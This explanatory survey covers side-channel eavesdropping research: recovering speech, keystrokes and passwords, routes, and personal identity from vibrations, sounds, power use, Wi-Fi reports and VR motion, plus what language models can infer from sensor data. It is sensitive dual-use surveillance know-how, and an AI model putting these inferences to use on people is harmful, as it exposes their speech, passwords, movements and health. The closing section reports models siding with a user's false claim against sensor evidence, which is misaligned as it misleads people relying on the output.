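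The Mic-E-Mouse abstract reports a speech recognition accuracy of roughly 42% to 61% in automatic tests. The higher figure is for recognising spoken digits. The lower one comes from a task that the paper labels "speech" in some places and "speaker" in others, so it may measure who was talking instead of what they said. On a separate collection of English recordings, the system scored 62%, compared with 75% for the original audio.

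The experiment's conditions strongly favored the eavesdropper. The mouse sat on a thin membrane stretched over a loudspeaker inside a soundproofed box, and the sound at the membrane was 80 decibels. Fakih and colleagues say their results "represent an upper bound under idealized setups". Digit accuracy fell from 62% at 80 decibels to 54% at 70 and 20% at 60, although their threat model assumes conversation between 60 and 80. When they replaced the plastic surface with cardboard, accuracy fell to 23%. Using the mouse also masks the vibrations from speech, and a thick or rigid desk hardly transmits them.

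As in *Gyrophone*, a loudspeaker shook the surface the sensor lay on, so the accuracy figures don't show that a mouse on an ordinary desk can pick up people talking across the room. Websites are unlikely to be able to capture speech this way, because browsers normally report mouse movements far too slowly.

### Video of vibrating objects

Sound also shakes lightweight objects, and a camera can record the vibrations from a distance. Hu and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment, known as the Visual Microphone, that recovered sound from high-speed video of objects such as a glass of water and a bag of crisps. Each pixel shows very little of the movement, but a program can combine the changes across many pixels and frames.

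Fakih and colleagues compare several such channels and argue that the quality of the recovered sound largely follows how much data the sensor delivers. The video gave the clearest sound, and they estimate that it delivered more than 22 million bits a second, compared with 14,600 for their mouse and 3,200 for the gyroscope in *Gyrophone*. These totals cover everything the sensor records, however, and most of a video has nothing to do with the voice. The Visual Microphone also needed loud sound, from 80 to 110 decibels.

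More recent research uses the phone's own camera as the vibrating object. Many phone cameras have lenses that move to focus and steady the picture, and sound can shake these too. Studies in 2023 and 2024 examined this effect, and *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) looks for speech in the metadata that Android's camera software produces. An app needs the user's permission to use the camera, so this method matters most for apps that have that permission but can't use the microphone.

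### Headphones and radio beams

Headphones largely protect a call from the phone's accelerometer, because the phone no longer plays the sound. But headphones also vibrate and carry electrical signals, and researchers have recently tried to read these by radio. *EchoLLM* (2025) uses radar to detect the vibrations of bone-conduction headphones, which send sound through the bones of the head. The radar signal is weak, so the speech-recognition model also uses what the wearer says aloud, which often makes the other side of the conversation easier to guess. If the wearer asks "What time does your train get in?", an unclear reply is probably a time.

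Radar sends out radio waves only to measure movement that is already happening. InjectEave, a 2026 project, goes further and makes a leak strong enough to use when it would otherwise be too weak. Its project page, *A New Class of Injection-Induced EM Side Channels*, explains why ordinary headphones are hard to overhear by radio. Wires and circuit tracks act as small antennas, but they radiate efficiently only at millions of cycles a second or more, and audible sound stays below 20,000.

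InjectEave beams a steady radio signal at the headphones. Their amplifier does not respond in exact proportion to its input, so it mixes the radio signal with the audio. The wiring radiates the mixture at a frequency where it works well as an antenna, and a receiver extracts the sound. The researchers tested 11 devices, including headphones, a landline phone, fans and lamps. Besides overhearing audio, they could infer a fan's speed and a lamp's brightness. The project page lists maximum distances of 1 to 6 metres for individual devices, but also mentions threats from "up to tens of meters away". One demonstration worked through a concrete wall 30 centimetres thick.

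InjectEave's threat model differs greatly from that of a phone app. An app reads data that the phone already produces for ordinary purposes, and it can do so on a huge number of phones at once. InjectEave needs no software on the target, but an attacker has to bring radio equipment close to a single device and aim at it.

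## How can typing be recovered from sound and movement?

When someone types during a video call, the microphone picks up the sound of the keys along with the voice. The keys on a keyboard sound slightly different from one another, and a model can learn to tell many of them apart, though most listeners can't.

### Why keys sound different

Nguyen explains in lecture slides that each key cap covers a piece of rubber, a plastic part and a switch that closes a circuit. All the keys sit on one plate, which sounds different depending on where a key strikes it, much as a drum sounds different at its centre and its rim. The keys also vary slightly, according to course slides by the computer scientist Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. The space bar's size and shape are so different that people can often pick it out by ear.

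These differences depend on the individual keyboard and partly on the person typing. Two keyboards of the same model can sound different, so an eavesdropper can't look up what an E sounds like. Researchers have mostly either trained a model on labelled recordings of the target keyboard, or grouped similar sounds and used the statistics of the language to work out which letter each group represents. A few have instead located each key by the tiny differences in when its sound reaches several microphones. This works for any text, but it usually requires precise microphones close to the keyboard.

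### Labelled recordings

In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations*, a 2004 study from IBM, Asonov and Agrawal trained a neural network on the sounds of known keys. By Nguyen's account, its first guess among 30 keys was right 79% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance. On a different keyboard, the right key was among its top four guesses only about half the time. Asonov and Agrawal also found that sound can reveal which key is pressed on laptop keyboards, telephones and cash machine keypads.

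Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) applied a newer image-recognition model to spectrograms of the clicks. Fortune (2023) reported that it identified 95% of keystrokes on a MacBook Pro from a nearby phone's recording and 93% from a Zoom recording. According to Royal Holloway's *Study suggests that AI can detect your password* (2023), the researchers pressed each of 36 keys 25 times in a row, varying the finger and the pressure, rather than typing text. In ordinary typing, the fingers reach each key from different directions and one stroke quickly follows another. The researchers also recorded each key separately, so differences between recordings, such as a faint hum, could have helped the model.

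The recordings are artificial, and there are few of them. *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy KeyboardsViable* (Ayati, Park and colleagues, 2025) reused them and raised the best scores to 100% for the phone and 98.9% for Zoom. Its best scores are all multiples of one ninetieth, so the test set apparently contained only 90 key presses, and a gain of five percentage points would mean four or five more correct presses. Some models' results also varied widely between training runs. One averaged 54.7% on the Zoom recordings over five runs, although its best run reached 98.9%.

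Noise makes it much harder to recover typing from sound. In a 2019 study, researchers using several phones as microphones recognised 41.8% of keystrokes and 27% of words in noisy surroundings, according to *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (Park, Ayati and Cai, 2025).

### Reading the sounds as a code

An eavesdropper rarely has a recording of the victim's keyboard labeled with the keys pressed. Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005) showed in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* how to recover typing without one. Their program grouped the keystrokes by sound and then treated the groups as symbols in an unknown code.

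If a four-letter word begins and ends with the same sound, it could be "that", which would give the program a candidate sound for T. The program can then check whether T makes sense everywhere else that sound occurs. Real recordings are harder to decode than a written code, because one key's strokes may be split between two groups of similar sounds, and two keys may share a group. The program therefore looks for the most probable sequence of letters, given the groups and how often one letter follows another in English.

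Once the program had recovered some of the text, it used it as labels to train an ordinary recogniser on the same recording. *Acoustic Snooping on Typed Information*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), says the advance over Asonov and Agrawal was removing the need for known training text, a requirement it calls unrealistic. Zhuang and colleagues recovered up to 96% of the characters from ten minutes of typing.

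The recogniser also worked on random passwords, finding 90% of five-letter ones within 20 guesses and 80% of ten-letter ones within 75. A language model can't predict a random password, but the recogniser can learn what each key sounds like from the English typed around the password.

### Correcting errors with a language model

The two 2025 studies, by Park and colleagues in February and Ayati and colleagues in April, came from largely the same team and used the same recordings from Harrison and colleagues. In both, a model turned each sound into a letter, and a large language model then corrected the resulting text, for example by changing "attwnded" to "attended". The February study added artificial noise to the spectrogram images, while the April study added it to the sound itself, which is closer to what happens in a room.

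The researchers simulated the typing of 1,000 English test sentences by taking a recording of the matching key for each character and adding noise. They had no recordings of the space bar, so they assumed that the model would recognise spaces as accurately as other characters.

At the medium noise level, the model got about 85% of the characters right. At that rate, a five-letter word is entirely correct only about 44% of the time. The April study scored the sentences with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short runs of words match the original. On the phone recordings with medium noise, correction by GPT-4o raised the score from 0.08 to 0.92. With heavy noise, where the model got about 70% of the characters right, correction raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64.

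A much smaller model did almost as well after training on this one task. The researchers estimate that it has about one sixty-seventh as many parameters as GPT-4o. The training raised its score from 0.54 to 0.91 with medium noise and from 0.12 to 0.62 with heavy noise.

Ayati and colleagues conclude that passphrases made of ordinary words are no longer a safe alternative to passwords. This is plausible because passphrases also follow patterns in the language, but the experiment tested only sentences, which are easier to predict than a few unrelated words. Ayati and colleagues acknowledge that language models struggle with completely random input.

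In this arrangement the language model receives only the sound model's final guess. If the sound of a key fits W slightly better than E, the language model receives a W, with no indication that E was a close second. Its corrections also don't help the sound model recognise the next E.

### Letting language decide which sound is which letter

Okada and colleagues (July 2026) built a language model into the recovery process and used no labelled recordings. Their system groups similar sounds, as the 2005 program did, and first estimates how likely each group is to represent each letter. A language model that works letter by letter then processes the whole sequence. For each keystroke, it receives a blend of the possible letters, weighted by probability, and uses the text on both sides to choose among them. A larger general-purpose model then corrects the result.

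The system provisionally accepts phrases on which the two models largely agree. It uses the letters in those phrases to help identify other keystrokes that sound similar, then updates its estimates and repeats the process. For example, if the context shows that the missing letter in "th_" is an E, every similar click elsewhere becomes more likely to be an E, including clicks in words that the system could not yet read. Predictable text therefore helps the system interpret the sounds, as well as reducing the information it needs from the sensor.

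Much of the accuracy comes from this feedback, which raised the system's recovery rate from 47% to 99% on the first 100 keystrokes of a passage typed on a 2019 MacBook Pro.

The measure is the Levenshtein score, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered text into the original:

score = 1 − (edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

The mean score across four laptops and three texts was 0.941 with 150 keystrokes, or about nine errors in 150 characters. Two older decoders, which also worked without labels, scored 0.397 and 0.311. With only 100 keystrokes, the new system's mean was 0.442. The score probably rises so steeply because the feedback can't start until the system has decoded a few words correctly.

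The older methods also work when they have more typing to analyze. On the MacBook, one that matched repeated sounds against a dictionary reached 97% after 350 keystrokes, and one based on the 2005 method reached 97% after about 1,200. At the study's assumed typing speed, 1,200 keystrokes take five minutes and 150 take less than 40 seconds. So the main advance is that an eavesdropper needs a much shorter recording.

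### What the 99% figure covers

Press reports in July 2026 gave the accuracy as 99%. That figure comes from the most favourable test, which used one passage, one MacBook and an iPhone beside it. In that test the system made one error in the first 100 characters and one in the first 150. CyberInsider stated these conditions and added that other laptops sometimes required more typing. The average of 0.941 is a better guide to the method's performance on an unknown laptop, and the 0.442 shows how badly it can do with a slightly shorter recording.

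Okada and colleagues also recorded typing with a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations from a solid surface, either three metres away along the same desk or on the other side of a wall. They made other recordings through three meeting services, with noise suppression turned off. The table shows roughly how many keystrokes the system needed to recover at least about 90% of the text.

| Recording | MacBook | HP | Dell | Lenovo |
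|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact microphone, 3 metres along a desk | 150 | 150 | 200–250 | 150 |
| Contact microphone, through a wall | 150 | 150–200 | 200–250 | 200–250 |
| Google Meet | 200 | 200 | 200 | Over 250 |
| Microsoft Teams | 200 | 250 | Over 250 | Over 250 |
| Zoom | 150 | 250 | 200 | 250 |

The meeting results depend heavily on the noise suppression setting. The researchers describe their setting as a worst case and expect strong suppression to make the method less practical. They argue that their setting is still realistic because some people turn suppression off and some services offer it only to paying customers.

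Other conditions favoured the eavesdropper. The researchers typed everything themselves, and the three texts used on all four laptops were business emails with phrases such as "i hope this message finds you well", which a language model can complete from very little input. The system handled only lower-case English letters, spaces, commas and full stops, so it left out the backspace key, which most people use constantly. It also needs each keystroke to finish before the next begins. The study assumed a speed of 240 characters a minute, but typical users range from about 180 to 360, so a fast typist's keystrokes might overlap.

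The process wasn't fully automatic. Someone had to listen to the keystrokes and choose one example of the space bar. The researchers also built a tool that let a person check where the software had detected keystrokes and add, remove or move the detections. This manual work is a small job for 150 keystrokes, but it would be a burden for anyone monitoring thousands of calls.

### Random passwords

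The 99% accuracy in Okada and colleagues' study is for English prose. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Точность 99%. Новая акустическая атака идеально распознаёт введённые пароли по стуку клавиш*, wrongly applied it to passwords and called the recognition perfect. Okada and colleagues separately tested 100 random lower-case passwords, recorded through the desk from three metres away. Their system first learned the sounds from an English text typed in the same session, then ranked possible passwords without a language model.

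After a text of 426 keystrokes, the system's first guess was right for about 40% of five-letter passwords and 22% of ten-letter ones. We would expect those rates if the system identified each key correctly about 85% of the time and its errors were independent.

Even so, about 60% of the ten-letter passwords were among the system's first 100 guesses, out of 141 trillion possibilities. A website that locks an account after a few wrong attempts would stop most of those guesses, but an attacker who had stolen an encrypted file could try them all. The system did much worse when it had only 150 keystrokes of English to learn from. Its first guess was right for about 10% of the five-letter passwords, and fewer than 20% of the ten-letter ones were among its first 1,000 guesses.

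The test was also easier than a real attack would be. The passwords contained no capitals, digits or symbols, and their keystrokes were already identified for the system. Okada and colleagues suggest that irregular typing or improbable text could help an attacker find a password in a longer recording, but they did not test this.

### Phones and watches that feel the typing

Typing also causes vibrations, which motion sensors can record without a microphone. A phone lying beside a keyboard can detect each keystroke through the desk. Marquardt, Verma and colleagues (2011), in *(sp)iPhone*, found that the phone's accelerometer was too slow to capture the distinctive sound of each key. They worked with pairs of keystrokes instead, estimating whether each key was on the left or right of the keyboard and whether the two were near each other or far apart. Matching these patterns against a dictionary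 recovered up to 80% of words. Because the method relies heavily on the dictionary, it would be little use for a random password.

Tapping a touchscreen moves the phone directly, and in 2011 the *TouchLogger* app used this movement to infer what was typed. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* (Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues, 2017) showed that a web page could use the same signal without an installed app. The model identified a four-digit PIN on the first attempt 74% of the time and within three attempts 94% of the time. But it was choosing among 50 PINs it had been trained on, not the 10,000 that are possible. On iPhones, websites now need the user's permission to read motion data, but installed apps still do not.

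A smartwatch can track only the hand that wears it. In *MoLe*, Wang, Lai and Roy Choudhury (2015) put a watch on the left wrist of eight people typing on an ordinary keyboard. The system used the left hand's movements, and pauses that suggested the right hand was typing, to rank the words in a dictionary. The correct word was typically within the first 24, or within the first 10 if it had more than six letters, because longer words produce more of a pattern. This gives only a list of candidates for each word, but a language model could use the surrounding sentence to choose among them, as the keyboard studies show.

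### Typing with the eyes

On Apple's Vision Pro headset, a person can type by looking at a key on a virtual keyboard and pinching two fingers. During a video call, other people see an animated likeness of the wearer, called a Persona, whose eyes follow the wearer's real eyes. Anyone watching the call could therefore see roughly where the wearer was looking.

*GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) recovered typing from the eye movements visible in video of the Persona, without access to the headset itself. When people type, they blink less and their gaze jumps from key to key, pausing briefly on each. The software recognised this pattern, treated each pause as a possible keystroke and estimated the keyboard's position from the spread of the gaze.

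In tests with 30 people, the software's five best guesses included the right character 92% of the time for messages, 77% for passwords and 73% for numeric passcodes. Five random guesses among ten digits would include the right one half the time, so the passcode result is weaker than it looks. Apple fixed the problem in July 2024 with visionOS 1.3, which suspends the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is in use.

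## How can location and identity be inferred without GPS or a camera?

A route, a building or a person can leave a repeatable pattern in a signal, much as a family member has recognisable footsteps. Software can identify the pattern by comparing a new reading with earlier recordings of known candidates and choosing the closest match.

Inferring a location or identity gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Identifying one of eight equally likely routes takes three bits of information, while identifying one of a billion takes about 30. An eavesdropper who knows that a driver always takes one of eight routes home has already ruled out almost everywhere on Earth without any sensor data. High accuracy among a few known routes is therefore weak evidence that the same method could find a phone that might be anywhere.

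### Matching a drive to earlier recordings

A phone sending or receiving mobile data can use about 50% more power overall where the signal is poor than where it is good. The signal depends on the distance to the mast and on the buildings and trees in between, so power use rises and falls in a similar way each time a phone travels along the same road. *PowerSpy* (Michalevsky, Schulman and colleagues, 2015) used this pattern to infer routes. At the time, Android apps could read a phone's total power use without permission.

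The researchers drove each route in advance to record its pattern. Their software compared a new drive with the recordings, stretching or compressing them in time so that a trip in heavy traffic could still match one on an empty road.

| Possible routes | Earlier recordings of each | Correct route | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 85% | 13% |
| 17 | 5 | 71% | 6% |
| 25 | 2 | 53% | 4% |
| 29 | 1 | 40% | 3% |

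The tests with more routes also had fewer recordings of each one, so the extra routes account for only part of the drop from 85% to 40%. When the route was already known, the software could track the phone along it. On one 19-kilometre drive, 80% of its estimates were within a kilometre of the phone's actual position.

A harder test used routes that nobody had recorded from end to end. The researchers recorded 35 short stretches of road in an area of central Haifa, Israel, with just 13 junctions. Given the starting point of a drive, the software tried to piece together the route from these recordings. On the best phone, one of the software's two guesses was exactly right 45% of the time, compared with 4% for a single random guess. That phone was the same model as the one used for the recordings and ran few apps. A third phone of the same model, with more apps running, scored only 15%, and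 two other models scored 17% and 20%.

Other signals also repeat along a route. Nawaz and Mascolo (2014), in *Mining Users' Significant Driving Routes with Low-power Sensors*, recognised drivers' regular journeys from the gyroscope and accelerometer about as well as from GPS. Their aim was to provide travel alerts without draining the battery. Spreitzer and colleagues describe another method, which could identify a route from the timing of a navigation app's spoken directions. It relied on other apps being able to see whether the phone's speaker was on.

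### Matching turns to a map

A public map can replace the advance recordings because it shows how sharply each road bends, which software can compare with the turns measured by the phone's gyroscope. In *Inferring User Routes and Locations using Zero-Permission Mobile Sensors*, Narain, Vo-Huu and colleagues (2016) searched a city's road network for routes that matched a phone's turns, curves and travel times. The phone's compass sensor helped exclude routes that headed the wrong way. The method required knowing the city but not where the drive began.

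Four drivers covered about 980 kilometres in Boston and the much smaller nearby city of Waltham, where there are still billions of possible routes. The software's first guess was exactly right for 13% of the drives in Boston and 38% in Waltham, and its top ten guesses included the right route for 30% and 60% of drives, respectively. The drivers kept their phones in a fixed position, and the researchers adjusted the scoring to suit each city. But Narain and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that an eavesdropper could do better by tracking someone for several days, because a daily commute would tend to reappear among the guesses.

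They also simulated drives in 11 cities. Routes in Manhattan were harder to identify than routes in London, even though Manhattan had the smallest road network, with about 1,000 segments compared with London's 9,500. Most of Manhattan's streets are straight and parallel and meet at right angles, so many routes produce the same sequence of turns, while London's irregular streets make routes easier to tell apart.

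*PinMe* (Mosenia, Dai and colleagues, 2018) added readings from the barometer, which measures air pressure. Pressure falls with height, so after a correction for the weather it gives the approximate elevation of each junction where the car turns. Few sequences of junctions match both the angles of the turns and the elevations, so the number of candidates fell from thousands to a handful after the first few turns.

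Over 271 drives in three cities, the average error was less than 1.5% of the distance travelled, or under 150 metres on a ten-kilometre drive. The method still worked with one reading every ten seconds, so Android's limit of 200 motion readings a second does not hide a route, although it makes speech harder to recover.

*PinMe* started from the city where the phone had last used Wi-Fi, which it looked up from the phone's internet address, although its abstract says the method requires no prior knowledge about the user. About four-fifths of the drives were in Princeton and Trenton, which have far fewer roads than the third city, Philadelphia. Partly because of this, and partly because the two studies measured success differently, *PinMe*'s results look much better than those from Boston. A route that is wrong by one street counts as a failure in the Boston figures but adds only a small error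 in *PinMe*.

Mosenia and colleagues also identified all 30 train journeys and all four flights they tested by comparing the phone's data with timetables. For the flights, they also used the time zone and elevation at each end. The train journeys covered only three routes, all ending in New York.

Walking was harder to trace. When a walk could have begun anywhere in Princeton, the software needed more than 2,500 steps to narrow the possible paths to one. It did better when it started from the parking spot it had already inferred, with errors below 2.5% of the distance walked.

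Newer work tries to infer what kind of place someone is in rather than its address. Steel, wiring and machinery distort the Earth's magnetic field, and an app can measure the field without permission. Earlier methods required a survey of each building. *MarcoPolo* (2026) instead infers the type of location from magnetic readings, and suggests that marketing and verification apps could get the information they need this way without being invasive about location. That is doubtful when the type of place is itself sensitive. Mosenia and colleagues, for example, point out that a visit to an HIV clinic could embarrass someone.

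### Recognising people through Wi-Fi

Many Wi-Fi routers use beamforming, which means they aim their signal at each device instead of sending it equally in all directions. To aim well, the router needs regular reports from the devices on how its signal reaches them. The devices send these reports unencrypted, so a nearby Wi-Fi receiver can read them without the network's password. Anyone walking past changes the reports, even if they aren't carrying a phone.

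In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested whether a model could identify the walker from the reports. They recorded 197 people and obtained usable reports for 161, each of whom walked through the test area 40 times at a normal pace. A model trained on four-fifths of these walks recognised the person in 99.5% of the rest, compared with 0.6% by guessing. It also recognised most people when they hurried or carried a crate, although it was trained only on their normal walks.

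The model can recognise only people whose walks it was trained on, with about 32 labelled walks per person in this experiment. Todt and colleagues describe how an eavesdropper might label the walks by using a person's phone to identify them on ordinary days. The model could then recognise that person on a day when they left the phone at home, for instance on the way to a protest. The model always picks someone from its training data, so it would misidentify a stranger, though the study did not test this.

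Accuracy fell sharply when the reports came from a device in a different place than in training. A model trained on one position recognised fewer than 5% of walks from any of the other three. Accuracy was higher, at about a quarter, between two positions that differed only in height. In a café where customers' laptops come and go, an eavesdropper might therefore have to rely on a device that stays in place, such as a printer.

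Each participant attended for at most an hour, so the training and test walks came from the same visit. To check whether the model had learned changes in the room over the day, the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room made between participants. The model rarely matched these recordings to the person who had just left or was about to arrive, which suggests that it relied on the person walking. But it could still have relied partly on the person's shoes or clothes that day. Todt and colleagues list long-term reliability as an open question.

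They also tried the more detailed signal measurements from which devices calculate these reports. The same model recognised only 82% of walks from the measurements, even though a compressed report can't contain more information than the measurements behind it. The comparison was inexact because the two sets of data came from separate networks and the reports covered more radio frequencies. A model designed for the detailed measurements did better with them, so the simple model had evidently missed some of the information in them.

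### Recognising people in virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset and its two hand controllers report their position and angle 60 to 144 times a second. A multiplayer game also sends this data to the company's server and to other players' headsets, which use it to animate the player's figure. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked whether the movements alone could identify an anonymous player.

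They used recordings from 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a game in which people slice virtual blocks in time to music. The players had uploaded them to a public scoreboard. As in the Wi-Fi study, everyone had to be enrolled beforehand, here with five minutes of labelled movement. The model then picked the right player from the whole group 94.33% of the time after 100 seconds of new movement, 73.20% after ten seconds and 48% after two.

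The training and test recordings almost always came from different days, so the patterns last longer than a single visit. The model's results may partly reflect differences between headsets, since many people play on the same one every time and each type tracks movement slightly differently.

Identifying one person among 55,541 takes about 16 bits of information. According to Nair and colleagues, height, arm length and similar measurements supplied about 12 bits, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people. The rest had to come mainly from the way people moved. The model identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, even though five minutes of play could provide all the training examples it used for each person. The researchers think practice makes a player's movements more consistent.

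*Beat Saber* is unusually well suited to identifying people by their movements, because different players respond to the same blocks and the software can compare their swings directly. A person's height will be much the same in a virtual meeting, but their sword swing may be of little use for identifying them there. The study did not test whether a model trained on the game could recognise people in other apps.

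### Activity at home

A smart electricity meter records a home's total consumption, but some appliances change that total in recognisable ways. A kettle adds two or three kilowatts for a few minutes, while a fridge switches on and off day and night. If the meter takes a reading every second or so, software can match many of these changes to known appliances and infer when people cook, wash clothes or go to bed.

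Longer intervals hide most of this detail. A three-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours, the same as a 300-watt computer left on for half an hour, so half-hourly totals can't distinguish them. They can still show that a family is away, because consumption stays low for days. The inference is weaker over a single evening, because heating on a timer can make an empty house look occupied and people who are asleep use little power.

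The Wi-Fi reports used in *BFId* can also show whether somebody is at home. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this use in *Lend Me Your Beam* and warn that it could help burglars and stalkers. An eavesdropper checking whether a house is empty needs only a yes-or-no answer and does not have to know who lives there.

A tablet's light sensor can reveal what someone's hand is doing on the screen. The sensor measures only overall brightness, but *Imaging privacy threats from an ambient light sensor* (Liu, Wornell and colleagues, 2024) used it to form pictures. Suppose an app divides the screen into 1,024 squares and lights them one at a time. Light from each square bounces off the user's face to the sensor, unless a hand covers the square. The readings, laid out in order, would give a 32-by-32 picture of the hand's shadow.

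A single lit square is too dim for a sensor that reports brightness in whole lux, so the researchers lit about half of the squares at once, in many different patterns. Each reading gave one equation about which squares the hand covered, and software solved the equations together. A neural network trained on ordinary pictures then removed noise from the result.

In the main test, a mannequin's face was 12 centimetres from a 17-inch tablet and a hand stayed still against the screen. The picture took 17 minutes and was clear enough to distinguish an open hand from a pointing one. Using fewer patterns and switching between them faster cut the time to 3.3 minutes, but the researchers note that a typical gesture is still 10 to 100 times shorter. They also replaced the patterns with a modified *Tom and Jerry* cartoon, which would be less likely to make a user suspicious. That picture took 68 minutes,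 and they had to replace the face with a white surface to reflect more light.

The method works best for things touching the screen, because there is no lens to focus light from anything further away. Liu and colleagues produced a picture of a mannequin's face by placing an object in front of the screen to act roughly like a pinhole, but they used a camera instead of the tablet's light sensor, which was not sensitive enough. They estimate that a faster light sensor and a coarser picture could make the method 10 to 100 times quicker. A picture of a hand would then take between 2 and 20 seconds, and the shorter times in that range are similar to the time people spend on a gesture.

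## What can general-purpose AI models infer from sensor readings, photos and phone records?

Most of the systems described so far did one job each. A model that recognised spoken digits from a phone's vibrations could not work out a route from the phone's barometer, and building a model for either task took suitable recordings and some expertise. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4 or Gemini has already been trained on a vast amount of text and images, so somebody who wants to know where a stranger took a photo can ask in ordinary words, without training data or any knowledge of machine learning.

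A general model can apply far more prior knowledge to one person's data, including what a Californian street looks like, which drugs treat which conditions and which shops belong in which city. But it can't extract information that a reading doesn't contain either.

Attribute inference means working out a personal trait from other data. In the position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) distinguish it from the better-known risk that a model will repeat personal details from its training data. In attribute inference, the model uses whatever the user supplies to deduce a fact it may never have seen. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference and two other risks.

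### Sensor readings written out as text

The simplest way to give sensor readings to a language model is to write them into the question. *Penetrative AI* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) tried this with summaries of phone data and with raw numbers from a heart monitor.

The first test used 165 samples collected from a Samsung phone on campuses, in shopping centres, in underground stations and outdoors. Ordinary software condensed each sample into a few lines: steps per minute, the number and strength of the satellite signals, and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. GPT-4 then had to determine whether the phone's owner was moving and whether they were indoors. It was right about movement every time, which is unsurprising because the question included the step count. It was right about being indoors 88% of the time, or 94% when the question also explained how satellite signals behave and included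 a worked example.

GPT-4 inferred much more from the network names. From a list that included "EastPointCity" and "3DG Jewellery", it inferred that the person was probably walking through a shopping centre in Hong Kong. From other lists, it named Changi Airport and the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. The model was good at this because the names are text, so no specialist model would have to learn them one by one.

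The second test used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. GPT-4 received five seconds of readings as a row of 360 numbers and had to find the peak that marks each heartbeat. The researchers then converted its answers into beats per minute.

| Method | Average error, beats per minute |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, told what a peak looks like | 82 |
| GPT-4, also told how to search for peaks | 92 |
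| GPT-4, with the search method and one worked example | 1.6 |
| GPT-4, with the search method and two worked examples | 4.8 |
| Five conventional programs | 3.6 to 9.2 |

Missing one beat in five seconds changes the result by 12 beats per minute, so an error of 82 means miscounting by about seven beats, roughly as many as the heart produces in that time. With a single worked example, GPT-4 got the best score in the table, ahead of the conventional software. But a second example tripled its error, and four of the five conventional programs beat its best score when they had 30 seconds of data.

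Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) found much weaker performance in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, which tested whether models could tell what had produced a series of numbers. They had GPT-4 invent thousands of scenarios, such as a freezer slowly warming after a power cut, and write a small program to generate matching data for each. They then gave models only the numbers and asked them to choose among four descriptions. GPT-4 chose correctly 33.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 66.1% for people with data science experience who saw the same data as a graph. Showing GPT-4 a graph hardly improved its score.

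In another of their tests, GPT-4 answered 92.3% of questions about a single series correctly, but it scored 92.6% when the researchers left the series out. It could answer from the wording of the questions and general knowledge, so the high score is not evidence that it could read the data. When the questions compared two series, GPT-4 scored 52.7% with the data and 51.3% without.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. GPT-4 did well in *Penetrative AI* when conventional software had already turned the readings into words, or when the question included a worked example. Merrill and colleagues gave their models neither kind of help. Both studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models can interpret numerical readings.

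Language models can also handle only a limited number of tokens, or word fragments, at once. Long recordings have to be thinned out and rounded before a model can read them as text, and this discards information. *AutoIOT* (2025) avoids the problem by having the language model write a program that processes the readings at full resolution on the user's own device. An AI agent that can write and run code could do the same, so a model's difficulty with raw numbers does little to protect the person the data describes.

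### Joining a sensor encoder to a language model

Newer systems give the language model the readings without first converting them into text. Rosenblattl, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *PocketTSLM*, describe one that runs entirely on an iPhone. It cuts the recording into short pieces, and a neural network called an encoder turns each piece into a list of numbers that captures its shape. A second, smaller network translates that list into the form the language model uses to represent words. The model then processes the recording and the question as a single sequence and answers in ordinary language.

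The new form takes up about a twelfth of the space that text would. Ten seconds of a hospital-style ECG with 12 channels would need 36,000 tokens as text, far more than the 8,192 that the language model in PocketTSLM can handle. In the new form, it needs only 3,000.

The main test was sleep staging, or identifying someone's stage of sleep from half a minute of brain activity. PocketTSLM got 17 of 20 recordings right. With so few recordings, the true rate could be about 16 percentage points higher or lower, but OpenTSLM, the larger project that Rosenblattl and colleagues took the model from, reported 81% on the full test set. OpenTSLM also provides the clearest evidence that the encoder matters. The system with the encoder scored 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the same language model scored 9 when trained on the same signals as text.

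Other teams have applied the idea to wearable devices. SensorLM trains an encoder on continuous wearable data, and SensorLLM recognises activities such as walking by connecting motion readings to language.

These systems are only partly general. PocketTSLM can explain its answer in words, but it needs one set of adjustments for heart signals and another for brain signals, each trained on labelled recordings. Its small language model also has far less general knowledge than GPT-4. An eavesdropper with a new kind of sensor data would still have to do most of the work of building a specialist model.

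### When the user contradicts the sensor

A person's own account sometimes conflicts with the data from their device. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, built 252 test cases in which the sensor data pointed to the correct answer and a sentence from the user pointed to a wrong one. In one, the motion readings indicated walking while the user claimed to be sitting at a desk. Four open models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, chose among four possible answers.

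| Form of the sensor data | Chose the sensor's answer | Chose the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motion statistics, as numbers | 0–2% | 90–100% |
| Smart-home event logs | 8–38% | 63–92% |
| Labelled health figures | 5–55% | 0–15% |

The ranges cover the four models. With motion data, the models almost always repeated the user's claim, and the largest did no better than the smallest. With health figures such as "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm", three of the four chose the sensor's answer more often than the user's, although many of their answers matched neither.

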